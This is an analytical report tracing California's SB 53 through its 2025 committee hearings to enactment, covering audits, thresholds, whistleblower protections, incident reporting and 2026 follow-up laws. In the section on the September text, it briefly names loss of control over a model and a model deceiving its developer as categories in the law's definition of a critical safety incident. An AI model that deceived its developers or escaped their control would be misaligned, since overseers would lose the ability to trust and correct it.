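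People who commented on the working group's draft in March 2025 had objected that the auditing market was immature. They said that outside evaluators lacked agreed standards, a developed science of measurement and access to the models. Staff noted that Bauer-Kahan's bills AB 1018 and AB 1405 had met similar concerns. Staff's answer was to wait until 2030 and let the legal requirement create demand for auditors. The amendments also addressed access by requiring developers to give auditors whatever they reasonably needed.

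The objection is stronger against tests of how dangerous a model is than against the audit in the bill. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes some technical knowledge, but it doesn't require a settled science of AI risk. This also partly answers Daylami's complaint that nobody understands the technology better than its developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer. But the audit would have proved little beyond whether a company had run those tests. The requirement was dropped in September.

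### The hearing on 16 July

Wiener accepted the amendments and told members that SB 53 was a "transparency bill", not a liability bill. He said the working group had included one of SB 1047's most vocal opponents, whom he did not name. He also said talks with industry and Newsom's administration had begun and would speed up, so members knew the text would change again.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who helped create what became Google Docs, testified that AI development was "as much alchemy as engineering" and that the bill would supply missing information. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke mostly about CalCompute. She said Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips that AI needs, while Microsoft had 1.8 million.

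On the other side, Daylami and Robert Boykin of the trade group TechNet argued that the bill's coverage should depend on the risk of the model, not the size of the developer. Boykin feared that it would cover harmless tools just because a large company had made them. The committee had partly dealt with this, since the amended text required transparency reports only for models covered by the developer's protocol, and a developer could leave out models incapable of posing a catastrophic risk.

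Both witnesses also warned that detailed disclosures could help attackers. CalChamber had compared the requirement to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The bill let companies black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if they explained why and kept the full text for five years. This provision answers much of the objection, though a company could also use it to hide embarrassing information.

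Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, supported SB 53 but told Wiener that the committee had had about a week to digest the new material, and that she thought the 53-page analysis was a record. She urged him to spend the next two months settling his differences with the opposition, and to reread the governor's veto message to make sure that Newsom could support the bill. Wiener replied that he had told people early in the year that he was waiting for the report, and had published an outline soon after it appeared. He called the matter urgent because Congress was doing "literally nothing", and criticised companies that had backed a failed federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

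Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, asked whether the committee was rushing, since the European Union had spent several years working out its rules with companies. She also worried that small companies could raise a billion dollars and then do as they liked with AI. The new revenue test widened that gap in the bill's coverage.

### Bauer-Kahan's argument

Bauer-Kahan spoke last, as recorded by CalMatters. She said the bill was built on a claim she often heard from industry, that companies know their own products best. Companies would write and publish their own safety protocols, and "then they will have to follow them". She saw this as a significant change from SB 1047.

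The text partly supports her. It required developers to implement their protocols, and a committee amendment barred them from making materially false statements about whether they had complied. But a developer could rewrite its protocol at any time, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not stop a company from weakening its commitments. The main restraint would be embarrassment, which works only if outsiders read the documents.

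She singled out the 24-hour report among the amendments. She said the bill dealt with risks to human life, and the state was only asking companies to bring in the police or public health officials when something went wrong. CalChamber had asked in its letter for more flexible deadlines, because a company may not know all the facts even after 15 days. That complaint is fair for a full report but less fair for a warning, which is useful because it comes before the investigation is over.

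She argued that existing law protected whistleblowers who reported illegal conduct, but much of what worried her broke no law. An engineer who believes that a model could help someone make a weapon may have no violation to report. SB 53 would protect employees with reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, and it counted contractors, unpaid advisers and board members as employees. CalChamber wanted a narrower definition of employee to protect trade secrets. This part of the bill would not protect employees who feared a smaller danger that broke no law.

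Bauer-Kahan again praised CalCompute and offered to help create it. She thought competition would make AI safer, and said a company needed a billion dollars just to "get into the game". The Chamber of Progress opposed the rest of the bill, but its representative said the group loved CalCompute.

She also told members that New York had already passed a similar law, so California was no longer first "because of the veto". But New York's governor had not yet signed the bill, the RAISE Act. BillTrack50 (2025) dates its approval to 19 December, almost three months after Newsom signed SB 53, so California still enacted its law first.

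### The vote

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted 10 to 0 for SB 53, according to the official roll call. Nine Democrats and Dixon voted aye. Democrats Isaac Bryan and Buffy Wicks and Republicans Carl DeMaio, Alexandra Macedo and Joe Patterson did not vote.

Macedo abstained on purpose. She had voted for the earlier text in Judiciary, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025), and told Wiener she looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor once he had worked on it further. The other four, Bryan, DeMaio, Patterson and Wicks, probably missed the vote. Bauer-Kahan held the roll open after the first count of seven, but staff had to process SB 53 and SB 766, a bill on car sales, before three o'clock. The same four were the only members who did not vote on SB 766, and all of them voted on other bills at the end of the hearing.

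The early deadline probably also explains why some sources give a different total. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), published just after noon in California, reported a vote of 9–0, and the bill's published history has the same figure. Bauer-Kahan told members they could still add their votes informally through the committee secretary, and one seems to have done so.

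## SB 53's return in September 2025 and the law since

The version of SB 53 that Bauer-Kahan's committee approved in July lasted about seven weeks. It still required audits when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations prepared *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for a hearing on 20 August. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Appropriations passed the bill 11–1 on 29 August, and further amendments followed on 2 and 5 September. The first round probably removed the audit requirement. The second was a much larger rewrite on the Assembly floor, which Wiener had negotiated with Newsom's administration and other interested parties.

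Bauer-Kahan opened the hearing on 11 September by explaining that the bill had returned to the committee under Assembly Rule 77.2 because it had changed substantially on the floor since July. Without a second hearing, the full Assembly would have voted on a text that no policy committee had examined. But the committee had little room to act. The text was six days old, the final floor votes came over the next two days, and the motion was to pass the bill without committee amendments. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

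### What the September text changed

The July version applied only to companies with revenue above $100 million. The September version had two tiers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the second hearing. Any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or had begun to, was a "frontier developer". It was a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers had to publish summaries of their risk assessments and a plan for managing catastrophic risk, now called a frontier AI framework. A smaller developer's transparency report needed only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

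This eased the bill for some companies and extended it to others. A developer with $200 million in revenue went from full duties to light ones. A developer with a billion dollars from investors and no revenue went from no duties to light ones, which included reporting serious incidents. That was roughly the case Diane Dixon had raised in July. But the fines applied only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored its reporting duties would not be fined.

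The Attorney General lost the power to revise the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology would send the Legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It could suggest criteria based on what models can do, as well as on computing power or revenue, but only the Legislature could adopt them.

Staff pointed out that the most serious risks may appear before release, while a company is using a model internally. The July version of the bill required large developers to publish their assessments of those risks. The amended version instead required them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the state would keep confidential. CalChamber still called the three-month schedule unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the reports. Confidentiality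 reduces that danger but prevents independent researchers from checking a company's conclusions about a model it has not released.

The September version of SB 53 defined a critical safety incident much more narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, which had always counted under the July version, now counted only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model no longer counted if it damaged only property, and a model's deception of its developer counted only if it materially increased catastrophic risk. These limits also weakened the 24-hour reporting requirement, the amendment Bauer-Kahan had singled out in July, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Staff again gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped someone make a bioweapon. If nobody had used the weapon yet, the discovery might not meet any part of the definition.

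SB 1047's exception for public information could have covered material that another AI had put online. SB 53 addressed this problem by exempting information that is publicly available in much the same form only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

A single maximum penalty of $1 million per violation replaced the committee's tiers. Staff called this much more lenient than SB 1047, and it equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. For small mistakes, though, the new maximum was 100 times the July figure, and companies lost the 30 days they would have had to correct a first mistake. CalChamber and its allies objected that a paperwork error could lead to a $1 million fine.

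The table compares the committee's July amendments with the signed law.

| July amendment | Fate | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly third-party audits from 2030 | Dropped | Companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Revenue test of $100 million | Changed | $500 million, with lighter duties below it |
| Fine-tuning counts toward 10^26 operations | Kept | Same rule |
| Publish capability thresholds and test results | Changed | Describe the approach to thresholds and summarise results |
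| Report the first time a model crosses a threshold | Dropped | No such duty |
| Disclose any ability to shut models down | Dropped | No such duty |
| 24-hour report of imminent danger | Kept | Extended to smaller developers, but for fewer kinds of incident |
| Attorney General may share incident reports | Changed | Office of Emergency Services may share them too |
| Yearly anonymous summary | Changed | Emergency Services covers incidents, the Attorney General whistleblower reports |
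| Penalties from $10,000 to $10 million | Changed | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Ban on false statements about following the protocol | Changed | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties | Kept | Same figure |

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry's lobbying had weakened the law. The committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

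### The hearing on 11 September

Anthropic, which had taken no public part in the July hearing, now sent a representative to support the bill. In its letter, the company said SB 53 would formalise what it and many of its rivals already did. It argued that without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

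The trade groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the changes but continued to oppose the bill, saying they would drop their opposition if he amended it further. In a joint letter, they repeated that the bill should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and quoted Newsom's working group in support. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. This was a fair criticism of the revenue test, which Bauer-Kahan's committee had introduced, but an unusual one for business lobbies to make, because following the advice would have put full duties on more companies.

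Dixon, the vice chair, asked whether people who intend to do harm would "even care about following the law". She added that they might run companies with less than $500 million in revenue and so stay "under the radar". Wiener replied that somebody can always go rogue, but that the bill covered the few labs able to train such large models, and that developers could make those models harder to misuse. When Joe Patterson asked about companies outside California, Wiener said the law would apply to anyone doing business in the state.

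According to CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan addressed Dixon's question at the end. She agreed that "nefarious actors" would not identify themselves to the state, but said the important question was whether the state would learn of the dangers that models pose. She said the whistleblower protections would let well-meaning people inside AI companies come forward, and she thought those protections had been in the bill from the beginning.

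Her answer works when a company hides a danger its employees have noticed. It does less about the people Dixon had in mind, who might work alone, abroad or with colleagues who share their aims. The protections had also narrowed since July, and now covered no contractors and only those employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Staff noted that outside testers and auditors had lost protection too. The narrower definition matters more than it would have in July because, without audits, the Attorney General would depend more on insiders to learn that a company was not following its own framework.

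Wiener again called SB 53 "light touch". Bauer-Kahan had declined to use that phrase for SB 1047, but this time she did not object. Her staff had called the July version "light-touch" and the September version "very light-touch".

### Bauer-Kahan's case for CalCompute

The September rewrite left CalCompute unchanged. Bauer-Kahan said it was the one part of Wiener's work on which everyone should agree, and that it would "truly make us safer, but also make AI more equitable". She argued that competition is one of the best ways to combat AI's many risks to equity, but that the cost of computing power keeps newcomers out of the market. She said more people could take part if California invested in a public computing cluster.

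She spent less time on why CalCompute would make anyone safer. The reason staff gave in their analysis was that universities usually study whether new technologies are safe, but they don't have the computing power to do research on the scale of the large developers. That is a better safety argument than competition, which Anthropic's letter had warned might lead labs to weaken their safety programmes. How far CalCompute improves safety would depend on who gets to use it, since researchers could use the computing power to find dangers in existing models, while startups could also use it to compete with the labs.

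The law only sets up a consortium to plan the CalCompute cluster. Its 14 members include academics, labour representatives and technical experts, and the state has until 1 January 2027 to send the plan to the Legislature. The planning will go ahead only if the Legislature funds it. The Government Operations Agency put the total cost of this work at $2.5 million, according to the California Legislature's Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action pointed to New York's Empire AI, which she said had more than 200 researchers about a year and a half after it began. Wiener told the committee that more than one California campus had already asked to host CalCompute.

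### The vote and the signing

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed the bill 12–1. Its published roll call shows that all eleven Democrats and Dixon voted aye. Alexandra Macedo voted no, although in July she had said she looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor. The other two Republicans, Patterson and Carl DeMaio, did not vote.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025). The Senate had passed the much smaller May version with no votes against. Jacqui Irwin, who had withheld support from SB 1047, voted for SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

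### Auditors and new proposals in 2026

Bauer-Kahan returned to third-party audits in 2026, this time starting with rules for the auditors. She and Senator Jerry McNerney announced two bills. Her AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors, and his SB 813 would create a state commission to write standards for their work. Her committee heard SB 813 on 1 July. Staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) that SB 53 was among several bills that had lost their audit requirements, and that California had yet to enact such a requirement for AI. They concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and competent.

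In July 2025 the committee had counted on SB 53's audit requirement to create a supply of auditors. SB 813 would instead put standards in place before audits are required. In the version the committee heard, the standards would be voluntary, and some would help auditors check whether a model complied with state law. A later Legislature could use them if it wanted to restore the audits in SB 53.

The committee passed SB 813 11–2. Bauer-Kahan presented it on the Assembly floor, where it passed 67–6, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It adds a new chapter to state law and does not change SB 53. As of July, the bill would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

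In 2026, Illinois passed a law that uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's but goes further by requiring yearly independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, which weakens the claim that leading developers could not accept an audit requirement, though CalChamber's concern about the quality of auditors would apply in Illinois too.

A federal law could still displace all of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also make large frontier developers hire a licensed auditor twice a year, though California had dropped audits from its own legislation. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of some state duties if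 it is at least as strict. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026.

In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, alleging that OpenAI had failed to secure its testing environments. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that the two main claims were unfair competition and public nuisance, which are older and broader than SB 53. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may be one reason the suit relies mainly on those claims. The July 2025 version of the bill would have counted a loss of control that damaged property, but the signed law requires death or bodily injury.

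Two days after Bonta filed the suit, Newsom proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems. He also proposed minimum safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on AI systems improving themselves. The oversight would restore something like the audits that were dropped from SB 53 while Wiener was negotiating with Newsom's administration.

### The computing threshold in 2026

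SB 53's computing threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the Legislature changes it, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold every year.

In their analysis for the September hearing, staff cited a projection that training some models in 2026 would take about 100 times the computing power used in 2023. That would be an increase from about 10^25 operations to about 10^27, ten times the threshold. But staff warned that as training became more efficient, a dangerous model might need less computing power.

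A dangerous model below the threshold might still fall partly under SB 53, because the law also uses the threshold to decide which companies are frontier developers. A company qualifies once it has trained, or begun to train, one model using more than 10^26 operations. It must then follow the whistleblower rules and, if it is large, publish a framework. Wiener told the committee that the whistleblower protections covered smaller models too. The law's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, also refers to people working with "foundation models", a term with no computing threshold.

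The threshold then determines which of the company's models the other duties cover. The framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and compulsory incident reports have to cover only frontier models. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving other models. A large frontier developer could therefore release a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without producing a transparency report on it.

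The July version would have covered more models. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, its duties would have applied to all its foundation models, except those it excluded because they posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited those duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener told the committee that this matched SB 1047, and nobody at the hearing questioned it.

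A company may publish much the same information anyway. Anthropic told the committee that it already released detailed reports on its models. But it argued for the bill on the grounds that competition could weaken such practices, and the law does nothing to prevent that for models below the threshold. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a violation if a company kept its computing figures private, because a missing report could mean either that the company broke the law or that the model fell below the threshold.

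Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the European Union's figure, would cover more models, but more efficient training could make that number outdated too. A test based on capabilities would track the danger more closely, but a developer could not be sure of the result before training, which was the problem with SB 1047's limited duty exemption. Returning to the July rule would be a smaller change. Companies could still work out in advance whether they had crossed the threshold, and those that had would need to account for any model that posed a catastrophic risk, however little computing power it took. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.
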